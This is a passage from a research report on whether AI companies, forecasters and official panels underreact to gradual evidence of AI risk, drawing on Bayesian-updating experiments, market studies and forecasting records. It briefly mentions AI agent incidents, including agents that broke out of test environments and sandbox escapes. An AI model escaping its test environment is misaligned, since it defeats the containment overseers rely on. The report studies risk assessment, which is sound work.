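Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amendment to its IPO filing with US regulators. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had linked to the original filing two weeks earlier. The declaration came 118 days after the coverage date of the August report, 88 days after that report was published, and 5 days after METR published its findings.

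The timing suggests that METR's work influenced the decision, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings, so it had seen them before publication. It may also have been reaching the same conclusion from its own data. Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such filings, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the point settled. The regular schedule didn't prompt the decision, because the next risk report wasn't due until February.

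Anthropic gave a different reason from METR's. The threshold is met if the company either observes a doubling or expects one. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It could therefore declare the threshold met without conceding that its August statement had been wrong, and the declaration did not resolve METR's disagreement about the past.

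The date matters for judging how fast Anthropic updated. If METR's suspicion about July is right, the company was about four months late. Anthropic's explanation implies that it neared the threshold only in the autumn, in which case it may have acted within weeks, and even before the threshold was crossed. An early-warning threshold is supposed to leave time to prepare, so it is sensible to declare it met on the basis of a forecast. Doing so would have been equally sensible in August, when the company's private estimate was already close to 2.

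### What other companies published

OpenAI changed a different kind of rating on 7 August, 17 days after disclosing its incident, when it determined that its Astra model might have reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A week later, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule this out. OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic and acted on its decision immediately. But Astra had not been released, so the case shows little about how quickly OpenAI would revise its rating of a model that customers already depended on.

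After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It said it had resumed most of the training by the end of August. Cotra points out that both companies reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety, and that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or prove false. Anthropic's "Low" describes the chance of catastrophe across a whole company, while OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a single model might be able to do, so the two ratings cannot be placed on one scale.

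There is much less to compare for Google DeepMind and Meta. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered both companies, but only for February and March, so it provides one outside assessment of each and can't show whether that assessment later changed. Neither company seems to have published a comparable series of ratings for the rest of the year.

A company's silence is not evidence of safety. On 22 July, Anthropic knew of no incidents of this kind because it had not yet looked for them. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers patterns across the industry as well as OpenAI's case. Painter is president of METR, which has seen inside several of these companies. Developers train and test their agents in similar ways, so others may well have similar incidents in transcripts they have never searched.

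Anthropic's delays may not be typical. Other companies may revise their private assessments faster or slower, or not make any between releases. Anthropic's mistakes are easy to date because it published ratings, kept the records and disclosed the errors, including some it had no obligation to reveal. Mowshowitz criticises much of the August report but was somewhat reassured by how much Anthropic had volunteered. Even Anthropic's record covers only two risk reports, and its public and private estimates of acceleration differed in a way that shows a published rating can lag behind what a company already believes.

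## Do people underreact to evidence that arrives in small pieces?

People often underreact to evidence that arrives in small pieces, mainly because they don't notice the pieces or don't add them up. In experiments, people who look closely at one weak piece of evidence tend to overreact to it, but they underreact to strong evidence and to large collections of evidence. In financial markets, people seem to overlook news that arrives gradually.

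Anthropic's record in 2026 cannot settle this question, because nobody knows how much its ratings should have changed in response to the evidence. Psychologists avoid this problem by designing experiments in which they can calculate the right answer.

### Bayes' rule and the bags of chips

The right answer comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is:

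new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 turns odds of 1 to 99 into 4 to 99, which raises the probability from 1% to about 4%. If several pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply.

In 1968, the psychologist Ward Edwards described an experiment, which EPFL summarises. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that the bag is the mostly red one?

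Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip by 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Most people said around 70%, which would have been correct after a single red chip.

*Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), a reprint of Edwards's 1968 work, describes changes of opinion as orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule requires, but too small. Edwards called this underreaction conservatism.

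Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments that varied the amount of evidence and how much each item revealed. Conservatism, or underreaction to evidence, stayed about the same as the amount of evidence grew and became weaker when each item was less informative. The second result suggested that the bias might disappear, or even reverse, if the items were weak enough.

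### Overreaction to weak evidence

For decades, hardly anyone tested how people react to small pieces of evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) looked at a survey of 21 earlier papers with about 500 experimental conditions. When participants saw a single signal, it was always strong enough that it should have moved them from 50% to at least 60%.

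They therefore tested much weaker signals on 500 people recruited online. A computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability, and participants saw the suit of one card from it. Each participant then estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits to create 16 levels of evidence, the weakest of which should have moved people only from 50% to 50.5%.

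Participants overreacted to signals that should have moved them to less than about 60%, and they treated the very weakest as twice as strong as they were. They underreacted to strong signals. The crossover came at about 64%. If *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people behaved on average as if it were 0.88 × *S*^0.76. The formula gives these typical answers for someone who starts at 50%:

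| Correct answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. People then sensibly guess that the strength is moderate, so they overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. The pattern was stronger in people who did worse on a test of careful reasoning, and weaker in those who had done more rounds of the task.

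Card decks are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. Fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth quarter, which matter much more.

Betting and financial markets show the same pattern. Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment in these markets, so the researchers tested for the pattern using a property of Bayes' rule. When someone follows the rule, the squared changes in their probability *p* add up, on average, to the fall in their uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). If a gambler goes from 50% to 60% and back to 50%, the squared changes add up to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, but the gambler is as uncertain as before. Gamblers who do this often are overreacting.

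Betting prices for about 260,000 sporting events moved too much early on, when news was weak, and too little near the end. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index also moved too much when the contracts had months to run, but moved by the right amount or too little in the last two weeks. People therefore overreact and underreact even when they have money at stake.

### Adding up the pieces

People also handle the quantity of evidence badly, so even if they overreact to each weak signal, a long series of them may not push their beliefs too far. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2012, a reprint of a 1992 paper) distinguishes the strength of evidence, or how extreme it looks, from its weight, or how reliable it is. People pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

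Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, illustrate the distinction with a coin that lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Four heads in five flips is a difference of three, which gives a 93% probability that the coin favours heads. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips looks less impressive, but the difference is four and the probability is 97%. A long series of safety tests, each slightly worse than expected, would resemble the 60 flips, with no striking result but a good deal of information in total.

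In one version of the card experiment, participants saw three cards at once. They gave the three cards less weight than one card that carried the same information, according to a 2023 draft by Augenblick and colleagues. However, everyone saw the single cards first, so some participants may have become more cautious as the experiment went on.

People can make large errors when combining just two pieces of evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Among babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait; among those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The two results are independent given whether the baby has the trait. How likely is it that a baby who tests positive on both has the trait?

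After positive results on both tests, the probability is 98.3%. The odds start at 1 to 99. A positive result on test A alone raises them to 7 to 3, so its likelihood ratio is 231. A positive result on test B alone raises them to 1 to 4, so its likelihood ratio is about 25. Multiplying the original odds by both ratios gives about 58 to 1. Test B looks weak because it raises the probability to only 20%, but the probability started at 1%.

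Piccione and Rubinstein asked 93 students at two universities a version of this question, and 3% gave an answer in the correct range. A fifth of the students averaged the two figures to get 45%, and others chose the higher figure or multiplied the two. Piccione and Rubinstein did not pay the students for correct answers, but the result surprised many of their own colleagues too.

Suppose one evaluator estimates a 20% chance that a model has a rare and dangerous ability, and another, working separately, estimates 70%. If they used different evidence, a committee that averages their estimates could badly underestimate the risk. Averaging would be reasonable if both relied on the same test, because the second report would add little. The committee therefore needs to know what evidence each estimate is based on.

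The effect of small pieces therefore depends on how people process them. An assessor might think there is a 1% chance that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, has a dangerous ability. Over several months, ten independent pieces of evidence arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which gives a combined ratio of about 6.2 (1.2¹⁰). The table applies the formula from the card experiment to this case, but it is only a rough guide because the people in that experiment started at 50%.

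| How the assessor handles the evidence | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 5.9% |
| Considers each piece as it arrives and overreacts to it | 10% |
| Considers all ten together, as one strong signal, and underreacts | 3.9% |
| Dismisses each piece as too small to matter | 1% |

The last assessor makes the largest mistake relative to the correct answer, yet might be able to defend each decision. Augenblick and colleagues accept that their theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that people pay attention to the evidence. People who ignore very weak information altogether underreact to it.

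### Noticing that something has changed

In the experiments so far, the truth stayed fixed while people learned about it. A model's risk can change, so an assessor also has to judge how likely a change was before seeing the evidence.

Massey and Wu tested this on 40 people at the University of Chicago. A computer drew coloured balls, starting from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a mostly blue bin. Participants knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw. After each of ten balls, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

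The probability that the computer has switched bins after a blue ball is drawn depends on the chance of a switch and the mix of colors in each bin. If the chance of a switch is 20%, and one bin is 90% red and the other 90% blue, a blue ball on the first draw makes it 69% likely that the computer has switched. If the chance is 2%, and the bins are 60% red and 60% blue, the probability is only 3%.

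Participants did not adjust nearly enough for these differences, a mistake Massey and Wu call system neglect. In their fitted model, people treated likelihood ratios of 1.5, 3 and 9 as if they were about 2.1, 2.8 and 5.5. They also treated a 2% chance of a switch as if it were about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as 10%. They were therefore most prone to overreact when the situation was stable and the signals were noisy, and to underreact when it was unstable and the signals were precise.

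This finding concerns where underreaction is worse, but underreaction was also very common in this experiment. The typical participant raised their estimate by 8.4 percentage points after a blue ball, when the correct increase under Bayes' rule was 15.8, and underreaction occurred in 11 of the 12 conditions. Practice helped a little at first, but the neglect persisted to the end. A later brain-imaging study, *Detecting Regime Shifts: Neurocomputational Substrates for Over- and Underreactions to Change*, found the same overall pattern.

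AI is an unstable setting, so people who assess it are probably most likely to underreact when their tests are precise. When a test is noisy, they might overreact instead and treat one odd result as a sign of a major change.

### Slow reactions in the stock market

Investors have strong reasons to react correctly to news, but prices sometimes take weeks to adjust. The best-known example is the drift in share prices after companies announce their earnings. If investors responded fully on the day, nobody could use a good announcement to predict which way the price would go next.

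Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas (1989) ranked shares by how far earnings had exceeded or fallen short of expectations. Over the next 60 trading days, the top tenth outperformed the bottom tenth by about 4.2%, according to EventStudyTools' *Earnings Announcements*. The top tenth did better in 41 of the 48 quarters from 1974 to 1985, including 11 of the 16 in which the market fell, so the gap is unlikely to be just a reward for taking risk.

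The timing also points to underreaction. According to *Post–earnings-announcement drift* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a second paper by Bernard and Thomas found that 25–30% of the drift came in the three-day periods around later earnings announcements. Those periods made up only about 5% of trading days. Investors seem to have been surprised by later results that earlier ones had made more likely.

The drift may have other explanations. Martineau notes that researchers generally attribute its persistence to obstacles such as trading costs, which can stop investors from profiting even when they understand the news. The drift has also grown and shrunk over the decades, so 4.2% is not a constant. Because an earnings announcement is a single, conspicuous event, the drift is evidence of underreaction to strong news, but it is little evidence of how people react to news that arrives gradually.

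#### The frog in the pan

Da, Gurun and Warachka (2014) compared gradual with sudden news in *Frog in the Pan*. They suspected that investors notice a few dramatic changes more readily than many small ones that add up to the same amount. The title refers to the story that a frog will jump out of hot water but stay in a pan that heats slowly.

Their measure of gradualness compares the share of days on which a stock rose with the share on which it fell. If the stock gained over the whole period, its score is the share of falling days minus the share of rising days. If it lost, its score is the share of rising days minus the share of falling days. A lower score means more gradual news. Suppose two stocks each gained 20% in a year. The first rose on 60% of days and fell on 40%, so its score is −0.2. The second rose on 45% of days and fell on 55%, so its score is +0.1, and its gain came from a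 few large jumps.

The researchers then looked at momentum, the tendency of past winners to keep outperforming past losers. If investors underreacted to the earlier news, prices should keep moving in the same direction as investors catch up. Momentum was 5.94% for the stocks with the most gradual news and fell steadily as news became more sudden, to −2.07% for the stocks with the most sudden news. The two groups had similar total returns beforehand.

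The gains after gradual news did not reverse in the long run. This supports underreaction, because prices that had overshot should eventually have fallen back. Media coverage tended to accompany sudden news, and it weakened the effect of gradual news, which fits the idea that people were failing to notice the gradual news.

Professional analysts' forecast errors were also larger after gradual news, according to a CBS News report on an earlier draft. Momentum lasted eight months after gradual news but was no longer significant two months after sudden news.

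Huang, Lee and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect between economically linked companies. When news about one company arrived gradually, investors were slow to apply it to the other, but they quickly absorbed sudden news of the same total size. This extends the original result to a different kind of return, but it isn't an independent test outside finance. The measure also infers the flow of news from prices, so a small rise each day may reflect investors' slow reaction to a single large piece of news rather than to news that arrived gradually.

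Attention could explain why these results seem to conflict with the overreaction to weak signals in betting and options markets. People who trade options on the S&P 500 follow the index closely and may read too much into each day's movement. A small piece of news about one company among thousands may reach few people who would act on it. An AI incident that makes headlines is more like a movement in the index, while a slow rise in a test score that one team records each month is more like the news about one company.

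### Why a group's average moves slowly

Economists can test for underreaction using only a record of forecasts and outcomes. If forecasters raise their inflation forecast and the new forecast still tends to be too low, they did not raise it enough. Coibion and Gorodnichenko turned this idea into a statistical test in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015) and linked the result to the share of people who fail to update.

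The link comes from a model called sticky information. In each period, a random share λ of forecasters do not update at all, and the rest adopt the best forecast available, *E*ₜ. Let *F*ₜ be the group's average forecast of some future outcome, and *F*ₜ₋₁ its average forecast of the same outcome one period earlier. Those who do not update still hold, on average, the old forecast, so:

*F*ₜ = (1 − λ)*E*ₜ + λ*F*ₜ₋₁

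Solving for *E*ₜ and subtracting *F*ₜ shows how far the average still is from the best forecast:

*E*ₜ − *F*ₜ = [λ/(1 − λ)] × (*F*ₜ − *F*ₜ₋₁)

The eventual outcome differs from *E*ₜ only because of later surprises, which nobody could have predicted. If a researcher plots the group's errors (outcome minus forecast) against its latest revisions, the slope should therefore be λ/(1 − λ). A slope of zero means the group used all the available information, and a positive slope means it underreacted.

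For example, suppose news arrives that should raise an inflation forecast from 2% to 4%, and half the forecasters update each quarter. The average rises to 3% in the first quarter. The revision and the remaining error are both one point, so the slope is 1, or 0.5/0.5. In the next quarter the average rises to 3.5%. The revision and the remaining error are now both half a point, so the slope is still 1. If only a quarter of the forecasters updated each time, the slope would be 3.

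Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to professional forecasters and other groups, in the United States and elsewhere, and found widespread signs of slow updating. This does not prove that anyone was inattentive, because a group can underreact even when each member makes the best use of what they know. Suppose everyone updates in every period but receives only a noisy private signal. Each person is right to move only part of the way toward their signal, say by a fraction *G*. The noise cancels out in the average, which therefore also moves by only *G*, and the slope is (1 − *G*)/*G*.

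The test can also mislead when the world changes abruptly. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, deals with errors that look like a bias but occur in models where forecasters are rational and fully informed. If forecasters sensibly allow for a sudden shift that does not occur, their errors may look systematic afterwards. Researchers should be careful when applying the test to a short record from a fast-changing field.

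#### Individuals who overreact in a group that underreacts

In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) tested both individual forecasts and their average for overreaction and underreaction. Individual forecasters typically overreacted to their own news, so when one raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it. But the average forecast underreacted to the forecasters' combined news.

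Individual forecasters can overreact while their average underreacts, because each sees only part of the evidence. Suppose five experts all start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each privately finds a different, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which should raise their estimate to 18%. They all treat the ratio as 3 and go to 25%, so their average is also 25%. But the five pieces together have a likelihood ratio of 32 (2⁵), which should raise the group's estimate to 78%.

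Telling these experts to react more strongly would be poor advice, because each has already overreacted. They need to see one another's evidence. If they exchange only their final estimates, they may take their agreement on 25% as a sign that the figure is right.

### Frequent small updates

Forecasting tournaments are more like risk assessors' work than card games are. Participants answer questions about real events, look for evidence wherever they like and can change their estimates until a question closes. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year tournament.

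"Small Steps to Accuracy: Incremental Belief Updaters Are Better Forecasters" (Atanasov et al., 2020) measured how often forecasters changed an estimate, how far they moved it and how often they confirmed it unchanged. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less accurate forecasters were more likely to restate their first judgement or to make rare, large revisions.

Small changes to a forecast are not a sign of underreaction if there are enough of them. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 12%, then 15%, then 19% may end up further from the starting point than one who waits for dramatic evidence. Bayes' rule also requires small, frequent updates when evidence arrives in small, frequent pieces.

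Some of the association must arise because people who follow a subject closely have more reasons to update. But the habit can also be taught. The researchers explain in Scientific American that they gave about half the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in prediction. The trained group made smaller, more frequent updates, and its forecasts were more accurate. The training may also have helped in other ways, so the experiment does not show that more frequent updating alone would improve accuracy.

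### From individuals to committees of experts

Few of these studies involved anything like a company's safety board or a government's expert panel. The slow movement of group averages seems the finding most likely to carry over to such groups, since Coibion and Gorodnichenko, as well as Bordalo and colleagues, found it among professionals working in their own field. The mechanism also fits AI companies, where one team may know about a failed filter and another about a surprising test result. A committee could avoid the problem by meeting to pool this evidence, but not by collecting a rating from each department and taking the median.

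The sticky-information model also fits a committee's published rating, in a stronger form. The rating does not change between meetings, so λ is effectively 1 whatever the members privately believe. Even after a meeting, coarse labels such as "very low" can hide small changes.

The frog-in-the-pan effect probably carries over to a committee assessing AI risk when nobody has the job of tracking small changes. The analysts who missed gradual news were specialists in the companies they covered, so expertise alone does not seem to prevent the effect. A written log of small findings might prevent it, because members would see the whole series instead of comparing each month with the last. The size of the effect in share returns has no equivalent in a committee, which does not trade.

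Laboratory measurements of underreaction can't be applied directly to AI risk assessments. Edwards's subjects knew exactly what was in each bag, while nobody knows how much more likely a given sandbox escape is from a dangerous model than from a safe one. Experts also have good reason to discount multiple reports that may all rest on the same benchmark. A committee that moves only half as far as multiplying the likelihood ratios would suggest may be underreacting, or it may be allowing correctly for overlap between the reports.

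Experienced assessors should overreact less to weak evidence, since practice reduced overreaction in the card experiment. But overreaction persisted in betting and options markets, so a committee could still overreact to a vivid but uninformative incident.

The wording of the question may also matter. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when asked to infer a hidden fact and overreacted when asked to forecast a future outcome. After an incident, a committee might therefore change its answer too little when asked whether the model is capable of sabotage, which is a hidden fact, and too much when asked how many incidents there will be next quarter, which is a future outcome.

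The tournament results are the hardest to apply to AI risk assessment, because forecasters in a tournament eventually find out whether they were right. A committee that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 will probably never learn whether it should have said 1 in 100, so it cannot improve in the same way. It could practise on related questions with early answers, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by March. Committee members who revise an estimate may also have to contradict a rating that their own organisation has published, which gives them a reason not to revise that the people in these studies mostly lacked.

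## Have forecasts and policy estimates of AI risk been slow to move?

Since early 2025, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. That does not prove they react too little to evidence. In a study related to harm, most forecasters erred in the other direction, expecting AI to help novices in a biology laboratory more than it did.

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster discounted the evidence, or because something happened that nobody could have predicted. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, described in the previous section, helps distinguish these causes by checking whether outcomes are repeatedly beyond the revised forecasts. Nobody seems to have published such a test for AI forecasts, so the evidence is less direct.

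### Forecasts of AI progress

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records on other subjects, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2% in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, or who were highly accurate on a public forecasting site.

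| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
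| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

These results somewhat exaggerate the failure, because Todd was writing in October and most of the forecasts were for the end of December. Until then, a forecast could be proven too low but not too high, since AI still had time to reach it. For example, Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may prove too high, but it was too early to count it as a miss.

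The misses also aren't independent. Scores in mathematics and programming, and probably revenue too, rose as the models improved. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would get every question wrong, so five misses may be little more evidence of bias than one.

Todd's explanation of his own errors bears more directly on underreaction. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible hedge when both trends seem equally likely, but it will look too slow if the faster one continues. It would have become underreaction if he had kept weighting the trends equally as months of results followed the faster one. By his account, he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate after that. But by then FrontierMath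 scores had passed the level he had predicted for a year later.

He also misread small gains on tests. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial but can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model scores 2% on a test of dangerous abilities, and its odds of solving a problem double every three months. It scores about 4% after three months and 57% after 18 months. An assessor who recorded the first rise and expected two more points each quarter would predict only 14%, underreacting to gradual evidence despite having recorded all of it.

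Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that needed new ideas.

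Over a longer period, forecasts have erred in both directions. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of "bias towards faster progress". The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated language models' scores on three well-known tests, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on several tests but 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Superforecasters' repeated misses are the most worrying part of this record, because a group that had learned from the first miss should have done better the second time, though the two groups may have included different people.

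### A panel that answered the same question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to providing a record of revisions. It surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In the summer of 2025, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel answered again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level each time:

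| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most individuals moved little over the nine months: about 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. AI did better in that time than most of them had expected, but the question was about 2040, and a forecaster could reasonably think that AI will matter about as much as electricity whether a given ability arrives in 2026 or 2029.

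The superforecasters started with lower estimates than the experts and moved about twice as far. They may have been catching up after reacting too slowly, or they may have had more to learn about AI. A third round of answers would help settle this before 2040. People who use all the evidence they have cannot predict which way they will next change their minds, so if the groups that raised their estimates in the spring keep raising them in later rounds, their earlier revisions were probably too small.

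For a stronger test, researchers would need to ask the same people several times to forecast the same near-term outcome, such as an AI test score on 31 December, and compare each revision with the remaining error. They would need many questions that did not all depend on a single surge in AI progress, and several years of data, because almost any forecaster looks slow in a year when AI beats expectations.

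The spring survey also shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. When it opened on 20 April, the longest software task that any measured model could complete 80% of the time took a skilled human 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Most of the progress expected over eight months had appeared in 18 days. A developer that had scheduled its next assessment using the April forecast would have needed to bring it forward almost at once.

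### Forecasts of biological risk

Underestimating how quickly AI will improve can also distort an estimate of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people.

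The median expert put this at 0.3%. The researchers then asked for new estimates under 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some ability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert estimate for that scenario rose to 1.5%, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

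Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But when the researchers and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

Anyone who held both median estimates, a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if AI met the condition, must have thought the condition unlikely to be met. They could have given it at most a 20% chance, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%. If they put the risk without the condition at 0.25%, they would have given it only a 4% chance. On learning that AI had met the condition, they should have raised their overall estimate most of the way to 1.5%, unless something else had changed. Medians can come from different people,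 though, so possibly nobody in the study held exactly these beliefs.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that experts' estimates did not rise that far. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a very similar question about 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have pushed the answers up slightly.

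This looks like underreaction, but the second group may have doubted that success on a written test would help anyone make a virus. They may also have expected better safeguards. In the earlier study, the median expert estimated a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

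#### A laboratory trial that lowered the estimates

The second survey accompanied a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 153 participants attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

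| | Completed all three main tasks, internet only | Completed all three, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. If the two groups were about the same size, only four or five people succeeded in each. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but it is strong evidence against the 27% that the median forecaster expected. Newer models may also help more than the mid-2025 models did.

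Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged, even though the result had surprised most of the group. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Those who kept their estimate may have been right to, since a state laboratory or an accidental leak could cause an outbreak without help from novices.

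A different result would have moved the same people's estimates in the opposite direction. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a 2026 repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%.

The first survey also asked forecasters how different trial results would change their estimates of the risk. Comparing these answers with their later estimates can show underreaction even if nobody ever learns the true risk. If someone writes in August that a certain result would halve their estimate, then lowers it by only a tenth when that result arrives, they have reacted less than they thought they should. A company's safety board could ask the same kind of question before each important test.

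Together, the two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. An assessor who corrected only the first mistake would overestimate the danger. Similarly, Todd reports that AI's abilities grew faster than forecasters expected, but that most forecasters correctly predicted little effect so far on employment or economic output.

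### Official estimates

Governments have less experience revising their estimates of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report* has one of the longer public records of such revisions. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second on 3 February 2026, and its experts published two shorter documents, called key updates, in between.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, wrote with Clare and Prunkl that a single annual report could not keep up with the changes in AI and its potential risks. This was their reason for the report's *First key update* (2025), published on 15 October, which covered new abilities and their implications for risk. The *Second key update* (2025) followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and how developers manage risk.

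Policymakers waited about nine months for the first revision, then six weeks for the second and ten weeks for the next full edition. The first update departed from the annual schedule, since the experts published it in response to developments in AI. The second came so soon before the full edition that it shortened readers' wait only slightly.

It is hard to tell whether the experts changed their minds enough. The report reviews the evidence but gives no overall probability of catastrophe, so nobody can calculate how much they revised their views. Its format also limits how quickly it can reflect new evidence. The February 2026 edition, for example, contains nothing about the AI agents that broke out of test environments that summer.

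The EU's Code of Practice could produce better data by requiring developers to estimate when they will first have a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached so far. Developers define these tiers, usually by what a model can do. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain their assumptions. They may also draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts made with other developers, which could help a company whose own staff struggle to judge their product objectively.

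The AI Office can check the dates in these estimates. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, says in March that it will reach the next tier in 21 months. In June it says 15 months, and in September it says 9. Each time, three months have passed but the remaining time has fallen by six, so the expected date is three months earlier than before. Two such changes at one company could be chance. If most companies kept moving their dates earlier, the AI Office would have good reason to think they were revising too little, and to plan for earlier dates than they gave.

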